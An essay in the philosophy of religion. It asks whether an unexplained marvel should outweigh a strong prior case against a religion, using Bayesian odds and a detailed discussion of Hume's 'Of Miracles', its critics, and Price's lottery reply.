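# Miracles as symmetry breakers: when a prior case against a religion outweighs an unexplained event

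## The question and the reasoning it needs

A miracle is, roughly, an event that nature could not have produced on its own and that a god or some other supernatural agent brought about. Many religions have stories of miracles, as Eve observes in *Monotheism and Miracle*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Miracles* describes the appeal to miracles as historically one of the main arguments for specific forms of theism. The argument is that something extraordinary happened and that the act of a particular deity explains it best. Whether that reasoning works is a question for the philosophy of religion and for epistemology, which studies when a belief is reasonable.

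The question matters most to someone who hasn't made up their mind. Plenty of thoughtful people find several religions about equally credible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religious Disagreement* points out that whatever you believe about God or life after death, a great many informed and intelligent people believe otherwise. De Cruz's book of the same title opens with the young Joseph Smith, who later founded the Mormon church. Smith grew up in New York State in the early nineteenth century among Presbyterians, Baptists and Methodists who were trying to prove one another wrong. If any of them was right, Smith wondered, "which is it, and how shall I know it?" At fifteen Smith went into the woods to ask God. De Cruz warns that this familiar version of the story is somewhat idealized, but reads it as a search for additional evidence.

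Now suppose the additional evidence is a marvel, reported by credible witnesses, that favours one of the religions and that our undecided person cannot explain. But she also has strong reasons to think this religion is false. Perhaps its scripture contains serious errors about datable history, or it teaches something she is confident no good god would teach. Should the marvel outweigh those reasons? And may she still disbelieve the religion if she has no idea what happened?

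*A Clash of Titans* is a real example of this position. It is an essay on a debate about the sun at Fatima, which a Portuguese crowd in 1917 reported seeing spin and change colour. Its writer, who already believes in God, concludes that Fatima was not a miracle, and adds that a genuine miracle there would have moved them towards Catholicism but not enough to convert them. That could be stubbornness or good reasoning, depending on how strong the evidence from the event is compared with the other evidence.

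### What counts as a miracle

The most famous definition comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who in 1748 called a miracle "a violation of the laws of nature". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists objections to it, starting with the fact that people talked about miracles for many centuries before anyone had the modern concept of a natural law. It is also hard to say which law a given miracle violates. A resurrection would break the rule that dead people stay dead, but that rule is not a law of nature in the scientist's sense. The relevant laws concern biochemistry and thermodynamics, or something more basic. And on Hume's own view, laws are just summaries of what regularly happens, so an exception would most naturally show that our summary was wrong.

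Some philosophers have tried to repair the definition. Richard Swinburne suggests that a miracle is a non-repeatable counter-instance to a law. If the law is simple and explains a great deal, it may be more reasonable to keep it and admit one exception than to replace it with a far more complicated law that fits everything. J. L. Mackie, an atheist, took the laws to describe how the world works "when left to itself", so that a miracle is an intrusion from outside. This works, but the mention of laws then adds little. Mackie's version is virtually equivalent to the much older definition of the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who held that a miracle is an event that exceeds the productive power of nature.

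Other writers add a purpose to the definition. Samuel Clarke, writing in 1719, defined a miracle as an unusual work of God, or of some intelligent agent superior to humans, done "for the Proof or Evidence of some particular Doctrine" or to vouch for some person's authority. This addition is sensible because if a supernatural agent nudged a few grains of sand in an empty desert, the event would exceed nature's power, but nobody could build an argument on it. In *The Problem of Divine Action in the World*, Archer likewise treats the significance of miracles as a separate topic, and recalls the Greek word *semeia*, signs, for events that point beyond themselves.

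From here on, a miracle is an event beyond what nature would produce unaided, caused by a supernatural agent. The definition leaves out the event's purpose because that is much of what people are arguing about. If every miracle were by definition a proof of some doctrine, anyone who called an event a miracle would already have conceded most of the case. The drawback of including a supernatural cause is that nobody can call an event a miracle without taking a view on what caused it. Where the cause is still open, the right term is "apparent miracle".

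The definition also excludes good luck. *Miracles and laws of nature* discusses the philosopher R. F. Holland's looser usage, which can include a fortunate coincidence, such as a train stopping just short of a child. Archer begins with the calm sea and heavy fog that helped the Allies evacuate Dunkirk in 1940, which many people call a miracle. On the stricter usage, it was a miracle only if that weather would not have occurred naturally.

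### Three claims that travel together

When believers say that a paralysed man visited a shrine and walked home, they usually have three claims in mind. The event claim is that the man really was paralysed and then got up. The cause claim is that a supernatural agent healed him. The religion claim is that the shrine's religion is true. The question "Do you believe in the miracle?" doesn't distinguish between these claims, which causes a lot of confusion.

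Baden Powell, a Victorian writer on science and revelation, argued in 1859 that testimony can support an extraordinary fact but not its divine origin, which is a matter of opinion. That seems half right. The man's neighbours can report that he walked, but not who made him walk. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, it doesn't follow that all opinions about the cause are equally reasonable. The details of an event, and especially of its setting, might make every natural explanation hopeless.

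People who agree about what caused an event can still disagree about whether it supports a particular religion. *A Clash of Titans* distinguishes between a miracle that would vindicate the supernatural in general and one that would vindicate Catholicism in particular. *Against Muse's Miracles*, a critique of the Catholic apologist Ethan Muse, goes further. It questions whether a miracle can identify the agent behind it to someone who doesn't already accept the revelation that the miracle is supposed to confirm, without disputing the historical sources or medical findings. So our undecided person can accept that the man walked, and even that something supernatural healed him, and still reject the shrine's religion.

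### Breaking a tie

When she found the religions equally credible, she was hoping for a symmetry breaker, which is a consideration that favours one of several claims that otherwise look equally well supported. The term is already used in the study of disagreement. Suppose two friends, equally good at arithmetic, split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets 23 dollars each while the other gets 26. Neither seems entitled to insist on their own answer. Lackey (2010), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, argues that someone who starts with highly justified confidence in her answer may keep it if she also has "personal information" about her own mental functioning that serves as a symmetry breaker. For instance, she might know that she is sober and paying attention, but not know this about her friend.

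In *Disagreeing with Confidence*, Besong objects that, on the most straightforward reading, personal information would always break the tie for a person with enough justified confidence, and so would permit dogmatism. The worry also applies to religion, where "symmetry breaker" just means whatever breaks the tie, whether the evidence is public or private. If every religion has its marvels, a marvel can break the tie only if it is better evidence than the others.

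Miracles can still, in principle, break the symmetry between rival religious views. In *Mary and Fátima*, McNabb and Blado (2020) assume the Christianity of the Nicene Creed, which Catholics and many other Christians share, along with certain scriptural teachings about Mary. They argue that, given these assumptions, the events at Fatima were more to be expected if Roman Catholicism is true than if it is false. This comparison is fair, but it only compares Christian views. Someone who is also undecided between Christianity and Islam hasn't granted the assumptions and would have to redo the comparison without them.

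Other kinds of evidence can also break a tie between miracles. Hume compared the miracles of rival religions to an ancient battle whose historians "had uniformly ascribed the advantage to their own side" (quoted in *Hume, Contrary Miracles, and Religion as We Find It*). A reader with only the two histories cannot tell who won. If a treaty also survives in which one side hands over three provinces, the reader can tell which side probably won without learning anything new about either historian's honesty. A strong case against one religion might settle a contest between miracles in the same way.

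In the opening problem, the marvel supports the religion while the other evidence counts against it. Knowing that each can break a tie is therefore not enough, because she also needs to know which is stronger.

### Weighing with odds

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives a way to do the weighing. Call the hypothesis H and the evidence E. In its odds form the rule is:

P(H given E) / P(not-H given E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)]

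The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which come from the prior probability of H, or how probable H is given everything known before we count E. The second is the likelihood ratio. A likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true, and the ratio of two likelihoods measures how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over the other. The product of the two fractions is the posterior odds, which give the posterior probability, or how probable H is once we include E.

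Suppose the person puts the odds that the religion is true at 1 to 1,000, based on everything she knows apart from the reports of the unexplained event. She judges those reports 100 times as probable if the religion is true as if it is false. Multiplying the odds by 100 gives 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%.

Suppose there are 100,100 situations like hers, and the religion is true in 100 of them. Suppose also that reports this good would turn up half the time if the religion is true and one time in 200 if it is false. They would then turn up in 50 of the true cases and 500 of the 100,000 false ones. She knows she is in one of those 550 cases, and the religion is true in only 50 of them.

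So the marvel was powerful evidence, multiplying the odds by a hundred, but she should still think the religion is probably false. It would have needed a ratio of 1,000 to bring her to even odds. Swinburne calls an argument C-inductive if it makes its conclusion more probable than it was, and P-inductive if it makes its conclusion probable, for instance more probable than not. McNabb and Blado offer a C-inductive argument. The marvel in the example meets that standard but not the P-inductive one.

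The likelihood ratio is easy to get wrong. The evidence that goes into it is whatever she actually has, which for most people is testimony. Putting in the event itself assumes the event claim. "The religion is false" also includes many possibilities, such as lies, honest mistakes, unidentified natural causes, and other supernatural agents. According to *Against Muse's Miracles*, Muse accepts when pressed that the case for Fatima involves a comparison with a world where Catholicism is false and demons work great wonders. Evidence that strongly supports the event claim may therefore support the religion claim much less. If a rival agent would have been just as likely to produce the same marvel, the evidence doesn't favor the religion over that rival.

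### What "prior" means

The textbook chapter *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* describes the aim as finding which hypothesis is most likely true in light of the data "and any other evidence at hand". The prior accounts for that other evidence, whenever it was found. The word misleads people because it sounds like "earlier" or "prejudiced", but it means neither here. For example, a historian's discovery next year can count against a religion whose miracle took place a century ago.

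Feeling sceptical isn't enough to justify a low prior either, so our person needs reasons for the 1 to 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasonably says that people who deny a miracle despite substantial evidence for it should explain why the initial presumption against it is strong enough to override that evidence, or say what other evidence they have against it.

Because the rule only multiplies, the order in which we count the evidence makes no difference. Take two religions, A and B, that stand at even odds, and suppose for simplicity that one of them is true. The marvel is 100 times as probable if A is true as if B is. A body of historical evidence is 1,000 times as probable if B is true as if A is. Someone who hears about the marvel first should go to 100 to 1 in favour of A, which is about 99%, and then fall to 1 to 10 after reading the history. Someone who reads the history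 first should drop to 1 to 1,000 and then rise to the same 1 to 10 after hearing about the marvel.

This holds only if each new item is weighed given the items already counted. Suppose the historical evidence shows, among other things, that the leaders of A used to stage marvels. To someone who already knows this, the new marvel is much weaker evidence, with a ratio of perhaps 5 instead of 100, and the final odds are 1 to 200. Someone who learned of the marvel first must also finish at 1 to 200, so for them the discovery about staging has to count for more than 1,000, because it is direct evidence against A and also removes most of the support the marvel had seemed to give A.

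How the person we started with should treat the case against the favoured religion depends on what she counted when she called the religions equally credible. If she considered only their moral teaching and the sincerity of their followers, she still has to weigh that case, and it may well outweigh the marvel. But if she had already taken it into account, she cannot count it again, and even a moderately strong marvel ought to put that religion ahead of its rivals. The religion could still be improbable. Ten incompatible religions that are equally credible have at most a 10% chance each, and less if, as Smith wondered, they might be "all wrong together".

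A person who gives a claim zero probability can never raise it, whatever the evidence, because zero times any number is zero. Spinoza, who identified the laws of nature with the will of God and concluded that miracles cannot happen, would be in this position if he were wholly certain of his argument. So would a believer who is exactly 100% confident in a religion, since no historical discovery could lower that confidence. *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* reports that Rodney Holder and John Earman have both used Bayesian analysis to show that testimony can in principle overcome any prior above zero, however low. From a prior of one in a billion, five independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 100 each bring the odds to about 10 to 1 in favour. Most people who call a miracle impossible probably mean that it is extremely improbable, and if so, they still have to look at the evidence.

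## Hume's argument about testimony for miracles

Very few people who have to decide whether a miracle happened saw the event themselves, so nearly all of them rely on testimony. In *Of Miracles*, Section X of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume argued that testimony is not strong enough to establish a miracle. Readers still disagree about whether he meant that it never could be or only that it never has been.

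Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), traces the argument to Hume's time in France as a young man. It occurred to Hume as he walked in the cloisters of a Jesuit college, listening to a Jesuit describe a miracle performed in their convent. The Jesuit objected that it would work just as well against the miracles in the Gospels. Hume later wrote, tongue in cheek, that he "thought proper to admit" this as a sufficient answer. Parsons (2019), in *Hume's Beautiful Argument*, admires the argument's beauty, simplicity and power. Earman considers it an abject failure, though not out of piety, since Earman finds nothing attractive in Christian doctrine.

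### The argument step by step

Hume begins with the rule that, in all beliefs about matters of fact, a wise person "proportions his belief to the evidence". If something has turned out one way a hundred times and another way fifty times, we should expect the more common result, but with some doubt. If the count is a hundred to one, we can be fairly confident. If experience has never varied, we have what Hume calls a proof. Rockwood explains in *Two (Failed) Versions of Hume's Argument Against Miracles* that a proof in this sense falls short of a mathematical demonstration but, taken by itself, leaves no room for doubt.

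Hume then applies the rule to testimony. We have no guarantee in advance that what people say matches what happened. We trust witnesses because we have found that people mostly remember well, mostly incline towards the truth, and feel ashamed when caught lying. Since this trust comes from experience, experience can also reduce it. Hume lists familiar grounds for suspicion, such as when witnesses contradict each other, are few in number, have something to gain, hesitate, or insist too violently.

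A report is also less credible the more unusual the event it describes. The Romans had a proverb about stories they wouldn't believe even from Cato, who was known for his honesty. In such cases, our experience of witnesses gives us reason to believe the report and our experience of the world gives us reason to doubt it, and Hume thinks each reason weakens the other.

Miracles are the extreme case because the laws of nature rest on "firm and unalterable experience", which makes the evidence against a miracle as strong as evidence from experience can be. Hume writes that it would be a miracle if a dead man came back to life, because nobody has observed that "in any age or country", whereas the sudden death of a man who seemed healthy is not a miracle, because that has often happened. There is therefore a proof against every miracle. If the testimony is so good that it also amounts to a proof,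 we should accept whichever proof is stronger.

From this Hume draws the maxim that testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event it reports. When someone tells him that they saw a dead man restored to life, he asks whether it's more probable that this person is lying or mistaken, or that the event happened, and he rejects "the greater miracle". Even if the testimony is stronger than the evidence against the miracle, Hume thinks we should be only as confident as the difference in their strength allows.

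Hume's argument concerns the event claim. If nobody can reasonably believe that a dead man came back to life, we needn't ask who raised him or which religion the event supports. Earman thinks Hume paid so little attention to his contemporaries' views on the religious use of miracles because he expected never to need to address those questions.

Alexander George, in *The Everlasting Check*, disputes some readers' suspicion that Hume rules out miracles simply because a miracle would be an exception to a law of nature, and such laws have no exceptions. George objects that this argument would take only one paragraph, whereas Hume wrote forty-one, full of facts about history and psychology. Hájek (2008), in *Are Miracles Chimerical?*, also denies that Hume rules out miracles by definition. On Hájek's reading, Hume measures probability by strength of analogy, and finds miracles incredible because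 they are not analogous to anything in our past experience.

### Darkness, a dead queen and ice

Hume tests the argument on two invented cases, both of which begin on 1 January 1600. In one, all authors in all languages agree that the whole earth was dark for eight days. The tradition is still lively among ordinary people, and travellers return from every foreign country with exactly the same account. Hume thinks philosophers should then accept the darkness as certain and look for its causes.

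In the other case, all the historians of England agree that Queen Elizabeth died. Her physicians and the whole court saw her before and after her death, and Parliament proclaimed her successor. After a month in the grave, she reappeared, took back the throne and governed for three years. Hume says he "should not have the least inclination" to believe this. He would accept the public events but conclude that the queen had only pretended to die. He admits he might be astonished, because it would be almost impossible to deceive the world about something so important, and so wise a queen would gain little or nothing from so poor a trick. But people are so often dishonest and foolish that he would sooner attribute the story to the most extraordinary combination of dishonesty and folly than accept such a violation of the laws of nature.

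Religion doesn't explain why Hume accepts the darkness but rejects the queen's return, because neither story involves religion. He introduces both while explaining that his ban applies to miracles offered as the foundation of a religion, but he adds religion only after he has rejected the queen's story. He then says that if people ascribed her return to a new religion, that alone would be "a full proof of a cheat".

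The testimony also differs, and this seems like a better reason than the one Hume relies on. People all over the world report the darkness, and most of them had no chance to conspire. The evidence for the queen's death and burial comes from one court, and the historians who agree about them are mostly repeating what that court said. Nobody could fake a week of darkness on several continents, whereas a few doctors and courtiers could fake a death, however unlikely that is. Hume grants that the deception would be nearly impossible but still rejects the story.

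Hume appeals to analogy. So many things in nature decay and break down that, in his view, a worldwide disturbance like the darkness is already somewhat probable, whereas nothing we know of resembles a queen's return from the grave. This fits Hájek's reading well. Rockwood suspects that Hume can believe in the darkness because he doesn't think it would really violate a law, which would explain why he tells philosophers to look for its causes. But analogies are easy to find. Earman asks why, if the hardening of molten metal counts as an analogy for water turning to ice, near-death experiences and catatonic states shouldn't count as one for a resurrection.

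Hume had more difficulty with the example of ice, which he didn't choose, than with either case. Earman recounts the philosopher John Locke's story about a Dutch ambassador who told the king of Siam that water in Holland sometimes became so hard that it would bear an elephant. The king replied that he had believed the ambassador's other strange stories, but now he was sure the man was lying. Thomas Sherlock, in a defence of the resurrection published in 1728, used the story to object that if testimony can't support anything contrary to the usual course of nature, a man from a hot country should disbelieve a hundred honest witnesses who tell him about ice.

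Hume had no answer to this in the first edition of his essay. In 1750 he added an Indian prince who refuses to believe in frost and who, Hume writes, "reasoned justly". The prince could reasonably require very strong testimony, because frost was so unlike anything he knew. But Hume also wanted the prince to be able to come to believe in ice, and he explained how in a note that reached the printer too late for its proper place. The people of Sumatra have always seen liquid water in their own climate, but they have never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so they can't be sure what happens to it there. Freezing is sudden, so they couldn't predict it from watching water cool either, which is why ice is extraordinary to them, though not miraculous.

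That is a sensible view of ice, but it weakens Hume's argument considerably, because uniform experience is now a proof only about cases "where all the circumstances are the same". Earman objects that we investigate nature partly to find out which circumstances matter. The prince didn't know that temperature was one of them. Pooling everyone's experience doesn't help either. If our species arose in the heat of Africa, the whole human race once had the same evidence as the prince.

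### The complaints about actual witnesses

In Part 1 of the essay, Hume allows that testimony for a miracle might amount to a proof. He opens Part 2 by saying that this was "a great deal too liberal", and spends most of the rest of it on how bad the witnesses have been.

According to Hume, no miracle in history has had enough witnesses of the right kind. They would have to be so sensible and well educated that we could rule out delusion, so honest that we could rule out fraud, and reputable enough to have much to lose if caught lying. The event would also have to be public, in a celebrated part of the world, where a fraud could hardly escape exposure.

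He also thinks that people enjoy marvels. Surprise and wonder are pleasant, and even people who don't believe a strange story like to pass it on. Hume compares this to gossip in country towns, where two young people of the same rank can't meet twice without the whole neighbourhood saying they will marry. He thinks religion makes testimony even less reliable. A believer may imagine what isn't there, may know that the story is false and keep telling it for the sake of "so holy a cause", or may like being a prophet.

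Then comes the claim that miracles abound chiefly among "ignorant and barbarous nations". Hume's example is Alexander, a false prophet who started out in Paphlagonia, in what is now Turkey, where he found the people easy to fool. His fame grew as it travelled, until the emperor Marcus Aurelius trusted his prophecies about a military expedition. Hume believes that the philosophers would have finished him off if he had started in Athens. Timing helps impostors as well. Educated people ignore a new religion while it is small, and by the time they want to investigate, the witnesses and records have gone. (A further complaint, that the miracles of rival religions undermine one another, is a separate argument.)

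Hume's remark about barbarous nations is largely prejudice. It also fits poorly with his own account of cures in Paris, which he rejects even though witnesses swore to them before judges in what he calls "a learned age". His point about the love of wonder is much stronger. If people readily produce and spread miracle stories when nothing miraculous has happened, then such a story is fairly likely whether or not there was a miracle, so its likelihood ratio is small.

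Earman complains that this was a platitude even in 1748, and that the defenders of miracles accepted it too. He also asks which witnesses we're talking about. Religious enthusiasts in general may be easy to deceive, but witnesses who think faith shouldn't depend on miracles, and who are determined to keep false ones out of the record, might be wrong much less often. This seems right, so Hume's complaints are most useful for a report we know little about. Once we know who the witnesses were and how they behaved, we should use that instead.

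### Never, or not so far?

Rockwood distinguishes two versions of the argument. On the probability version, experience makes a miracle so improbable that only overwhelming testimony could make it credible, and nobody has ever had testimony that good. On the proof version, no testimony could be enough, because an event that would violate a law of nature can be rejected on that ground alone.

Several features of the essay support the milder version. The maxim contains an "unless", which would be odd if Hume thought the condition could never be met. He says he would believe in the eight days of darkness. If Part 1 had already shown that no testimony could succeed, he would not have needed a Part 2, twice as long, on the failings of witnesses. He also softened his wording. In the first edition he wrote that no testimony for a miracle "can ever possibly" amount to a probability, but from 1768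 onwards he wrote only that none ever "has".

The other side can point to Hume's tone. He boasts that his argument will be "an everlasting check" on superstition. He has no inclination at all to believe in the queen's return, and he recommends rejecting a religious version of it without further examination. In a letter he describes the proof against a miracle as "full and certain when taken alone". Rockwood, who tentatively prefers this reading, explains the "unless" by noting that everyone in the eighteenth-century debate accepted the maxim, including believers. Hume could therefore use it as a premise and leave readers to see that no testimony meets it. In the paragraph where Hume softens his wording, he still states that no human testimony can prove a miracle.

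That sentence continues, however, "and make it a just foundation" for a system of religion. Earman therefore thinks the absolute ban covers only miracles with religious significance, which fits most of the text except the example of the queen. According to a lecture in the University of Western Ontario's *Hume on Miracles*, Hume argues both that no eyewitness report could be adequate and that none has been. Perhaps he wanted both, since he was trying to win an argument with the churches as well as write a treatise on evidence. The essay moves between the two claims without much warning.

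Whichever version Hume meant, the probability version is the one worth defending. In modern terms, the proof version seems to require that uniform experience gives a law of nature a probability of 1 and a violation of it a probability of 0. No testimony could raise a probability of 0, and no finite amount of past experience could justify assigning it. On the probability version, the prior is very low but above 0, so enough good testimony can overcome it, as Hume's critic Richard Price argued in the 1760s.

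### Testing the maxim

Earman objects that Hume's maxim is empty. If we compare the probability of the miracle with the probability that the testimony is false, after taking all the evidence into account, the maxim amounts to the rule that we should believe in a miracle only when it is more probable than not. George Campbell, a Scottish minister who replied to Hume in 1762, granted that the maxim was most certainly true, but called it the least significant truth that "ever perhaps was ushered into the world with such solemnity".

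Millican, in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* (2025), thinks Hume meant something more substantial. On his reading, we should compare how improbable the event was before anyone reported it with how improbable it is for this kind of testimony to be false. This method often gives good results. Suppose a test for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million is right 99.9% of the time. Among a billion people, Millican calculates, 999 of the thousand who have the condition will test positive, but so will 999,999 of those who don't. A positive result is therefore correct only about one time in a thousand. Most people would trust a positive result, but Hume's maxim correctly implies that they shouldn't, because a one-in-a-thousand error is much more probable than a one-in-a-million condition.

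Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets, and the local newspaper prints the winning number correctly 99% of the time and otherwise prints one of the wrong numbers at random. You hold ticket 718, and the paper reports that 718 won. You should believe that you won, even though the maxim implies that you shouldn't, since the paper's 1% chance of error is greater than your 0.1% chance of winning. The probability that 718 wins and the paper reports it correctly is 0.099% (0.1% × 99%). The probability that another ticket wins and the paper prints 718 by mistake is only 0.001%, because the paper would have to make an error and then pick your number out of 999 wrong ones. The report is therefore 99 times as likely to be true as false.

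Hume asked how often such a source goes wrong, but he should have asked how often it goes wrong in this particular way. Millican therefore revises the maxim so that testimony can make an improbable event more likely than not only if testimony of that kind would falsely report that particular event, when it hadn't happened, less often than the event would occur. This follows from the mathematics of probability, given the plausible assumption that the event is less likely to happen than it is to go unreported if it does happen.

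So we can't dismiss a miracle report just because witnesses are sometimes wrong and miracles are rare. We also have to consider how likely that particular story was to arise without the miracle. For many stories the answer will still favour Hume. A careless clerk is no more likely to write 718 than any other wrong number, but people who invent or misremember religious marvels tend to produce healings, visions and signs in the sky. The strength of Hume's case therefore depends much more on the psychology in Part 2 than on the contest of proofs in Part 1.

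### Is the experience really uniform?

Critics have long accused Hume of begging the question. Earman quotes Campbell, who asks how uniform experience can establish the laws of nature if, as Hume allows, almost all human histories are full of reported violations. Much of the experience Hume relies on is itself testimony. When he writes that nobody in any age has observed a dead man come to life, a Christian will answer that the apostles did. Hume can't assume their report is false in an argument for rejecting it.

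Hume could try to restrict "experience" to what each of us has seen personally, but nobody has watched enough deaths to establish anything about every age and country. We know about other deaths only because people told us.

Millican suggests a more charitable interpretation, in which Hume is arguing from the absence of any recent, well-attested resurrection and assumes nothing about the apostles. But the Christian insists that the dead normally stay dead, because otherwise Jesus's resurrection wouldn't have been so remarkable. She and Hume disagree about whether God made an exception in one case, and more examples of the general rule won't settle that.

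Even if every reported resurrection were real, resurrections would still be very rare among all the deaths in history. Before looking at the details, we should therefore still think that any given dead person probably stayed dead. This gives Hume a strong presumption against a reported resurrection, though not the proof he claimed, and it doesn't assume anything his opponent denies. The presumption is weaker against a case that the believer has reason to regard as special.

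### Would the argument rule out new science?

Sherlock's point about ice applies to discoveries generally. According to *Miracles are chimerical* (2020), a summary of Hájek's paper, some astronomical and quantum phenomena resemble nothing in our past experience. If lack of analogy were enough to discredit a report of a miracle, it would also discredit scientists' reports of these phenomena, which Hájek finds absurd. Earman gives the example of protons, which physicists have observed in enormous numbers without ever confirming that one decayed. By Hume's reasoning, they should be certain that the next one won't decay, yet they spend a great deal of time and money looking for a decay.

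Rockwood replies on Hume's behalf by distinguishing laws of nature from weaker patterns. If no moa, an extinct flightless bird, was known to have lived beyond a certain age, and a scientist then reported finding one that did, we should be willing to believe the report, because the age limit was only a pattern in the birds we had seen. A law of nature supports much firmer predictions. On this view, most surprising discoveries break only the weaker patterns, so Hume can accept them and still reject a resurrection.

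This deals with moas, but less well with physics, where scientists sometimes revise what everyone had taken to be a law. The prince might have thought it was a law that water is liquid. A better reply is that other people can usually check a scientific discovery. Peter Annet, a sceptic who wrote shortly before Hume, said that anyone who doubts that ice exists can go and look at it. Earman objects that this doesn't help someone who can't make the trip and has only the testimony. That is true, but the testimony is better evidence when the witnesses know that others can make the trip. If a laboratory announces a seemingly impossible result and five competing laboratories get it too, the later reports are good evidence even for those of us who will never enter a laboratory. A single past event can't be repeated in this way.

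This is a reason to ask for more evidence from the original witnesses of a miracle, but not to reject their evidence however good it is. The probability version of Hume's argument is compatible with new science, because a surprising finding starts out improbable and good evidence makes it credible. A miracle could in principle become credible in the same way.

### What if somebody is acting?

The most serious objection is that counting past cases may be the wrong way to estimate the probability of a miracle. Schmitt observes in *Hume on Miracles* that Hume has a second definition besides the famous one. This definition, which Hume puts in a footnote and calls accurate, adds that the violation comes from a volition of God or the action of some invisible agent. His argument makes almost no use of this addition, yet if an agent is involved, its purposes matter. For example, you can't work out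 whether your neighbour will give a speech at her daughter's wedding by counting the ordinary days on which she gave none.

Rockwood develops the objection from Mackie's view that laws describe the world when left to itself. Every dropped pen that falls is evidence for the law of gravity, but not evidence about what would happen if God wanted a pen to float. If we have independent reasons to think that God exists and would want to work a miracle in certain conditions, perhaps to certify a revelation or answer a prayer, then a miracle in those conditions isn't especially improbable, and ordinary testimony may be enough. To show how much the prior probability matters, Rockwood imagines a witness who reports an event 95% of the time if it happened and 1% of the time if it didn't. If this witness reports five heads in a row, which has a prior of about one in thirty, the report is about 75% likely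 to be true. If the same witness reports an event with a prior of one in a million, the figure is about one in ten thousand.

Hume anticipated this objection and replied that an almighty author doesn't make a miracle "a whit more probable", because we know what God is like only from the ordinary course of nature and so must still judge by what ordinarily happens. Millican, who has no sympathy for miracle claims, calls this reply suspiciously glib. He argues that miracles are supposed to be exceptions to the ordinary course of nature, and that we could recognise them by their purpose. If people in every inhabited land independently recorded that the stars had moved to spell out a verse from John's Gospel in Greek, their reports could apparently prove a miracle. The religious meaning would make the reports more credible, whereas Hume thinks it should make them less credible. Millican also uses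 Hume's example of the Indian prince against him. The prince was wrong to assume that water would behave in a Russian winter as it did at home, and divine intervention would change the circumstances much as such a winter does.

Rockwood admits that identifying the right conditions will be hard, so the sceptic can still object. Even a God who is certain to send a sign may be unlikely to send any particular one. Suppose God will certify exactly one true prophet with a miracle, and 10,000 people claim to be that prophet, with nothing to tell them apart. Each starts with a probability of one in 10,000, and a report from Rockwood's witness raises this to just under 1%. A believer would need reasons to single out one claimant in advance.

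Millican's own argument for rejecting miracle reports is based on their track record. People have reported huge numbers of miracles for countless religions, and in Millican's view not one has unequivocally survived critical scrutiny where scrutiny was possible. On this argument, disbelief in a reported resurrection is justified mainly by the general lack of evidence that any supernatural agent ever intervenes. The biological evidence that dead people stay dead adds much less support, since both sides accept it. This is a better argument than Hume's contest of proofs, but it is also easier to challenge, because a believer can produce a case and argue that it did survive scrutiny. Somebody then has to examine that case, which Earman thinks is unavoidable, however tedious it gets.

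So an undecided person can't get her prior for a marvel from the laws of nature alone. She also has to consider whether there is a god who would perform it in these circumstances for this religion. If she has strong grounds for thinking the religion is false, she has less reason to expect a truthful god to intervene on its behalf, so the case against the religion can make her doubt the event as well as what believers conclude from it. How much she should doubt the event depends on how sure she is about what such a god would do, and on whether it could have come about through another agent or without any agent.

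## How much testimony can overcome a low prior

When someone reports a miracle, either it happened and they reported it, or it didn't happen and they reported it anyway. How far we should believe them depends on which of these was more likely. Hume had no formula for the comparison, but Bayes' rule supplies one. Call the event A and the report of it T. Then:

P(A given T) = [P(A) × P(T given A)] / [P(A) × P(T given A) + P(not-A) × P(T given not-A)]

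The top of the fraction is the chance of a true report: the prior probability of the event, multiplied by the chance that the witness would report it if it happened. The bottom adds the chance of a false report, which is the probability that the event didn't happen, multiplied by the chance that the witness would report it all the same. A fraction of the form x/(x + y) is more than one half exactly when x is greater than y. So a report makes an event more probable than not if, and only if, a true report was more likely than a false one:

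P(A) × P(T given A) > P(not-A) × P(T given not-A)

Suppose an event has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, and a witness would report it nine times out of ten if it happened. If the witness would also report it one time in 1,000 when it hadn't happened, the report raises the event's probability to only about 8%. If the witness would report it falsely only one time in 100,000, the probability rises to 90%. The whole improvement comes from the lower rate of false reports, since the witness is equally likely to report a real event in both cases. This is typical, because the rate of true reports can't exceed 100%, while the rate of false reports can keep falling.

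Earman (1993), in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, reads Hume's maxim as this condition. The philosophers Donald Gillies and Howard Sobel read Hume as comparing the prior probability of the event with the chance of a false report. That test is slightly easier to pass, because it ignores the chance that a witness won't report a real event. If an event has a prior of 2%, the witness would report it half the time, and the chance of a false report is 1.5%, the event passes their test but is only 40% likely after the report. For a miracle the difference rarely matters, because anyone who saw a dead man get up would almost certainly mention it. The odds after the report are then roughly the prior divided by the chance of a false report, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows.

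### Price's lottery

Thomas Bayes, the English minister Bayes's rule is named after, may have begun his work on probability to answer Hume. His friend Richard Price certainly used it that way. After Bayes died in 1761, Price spent two years preparing the unfinished paper for the Royal Society, and later cited it against Hume in his *Four dissertations* (1767). Stigler (2013), in *The True Title of Bayes's Essay*, points out that the separate copies Price ordered had a much bolder title than the journal version. That title described a way to calculate "the Exact Probability of All Conclusions founded on Induction". Stigler concludes that Price almost surely wanted to use the paper against Hume, and that Bayes "not improbably" had the same idea.

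Diniz and Bellhouse (2022), in *Mr. Bayes and the classics*, accept this about Price but not about Bayes, who they think got the problem from a textbook on games of chance by Abraham De Moivre. Their main evidence is a book that the physician David Hartley sent to press in December 1748, which mentions an unnamed friend who had solved the problem. If the friend was Bayes, he had at most eight months after Hume's essay appeared to read it, find the solution and pass it on. That is little time, but nobody has proved that the friend was Bayes, and Hume had already published his doubts about induction in 1739, so Bayes's motive is still an open question.

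Price replied to Hume with the example of a newspaper reporting a lottery result. When the paper prints the winning number, we believe it just as much if the lottery had a great many tickets, even though more tickets made that number less likely to win. Price concluded that an event's improbability doesn't, by itself, make testimony about it less reliable.

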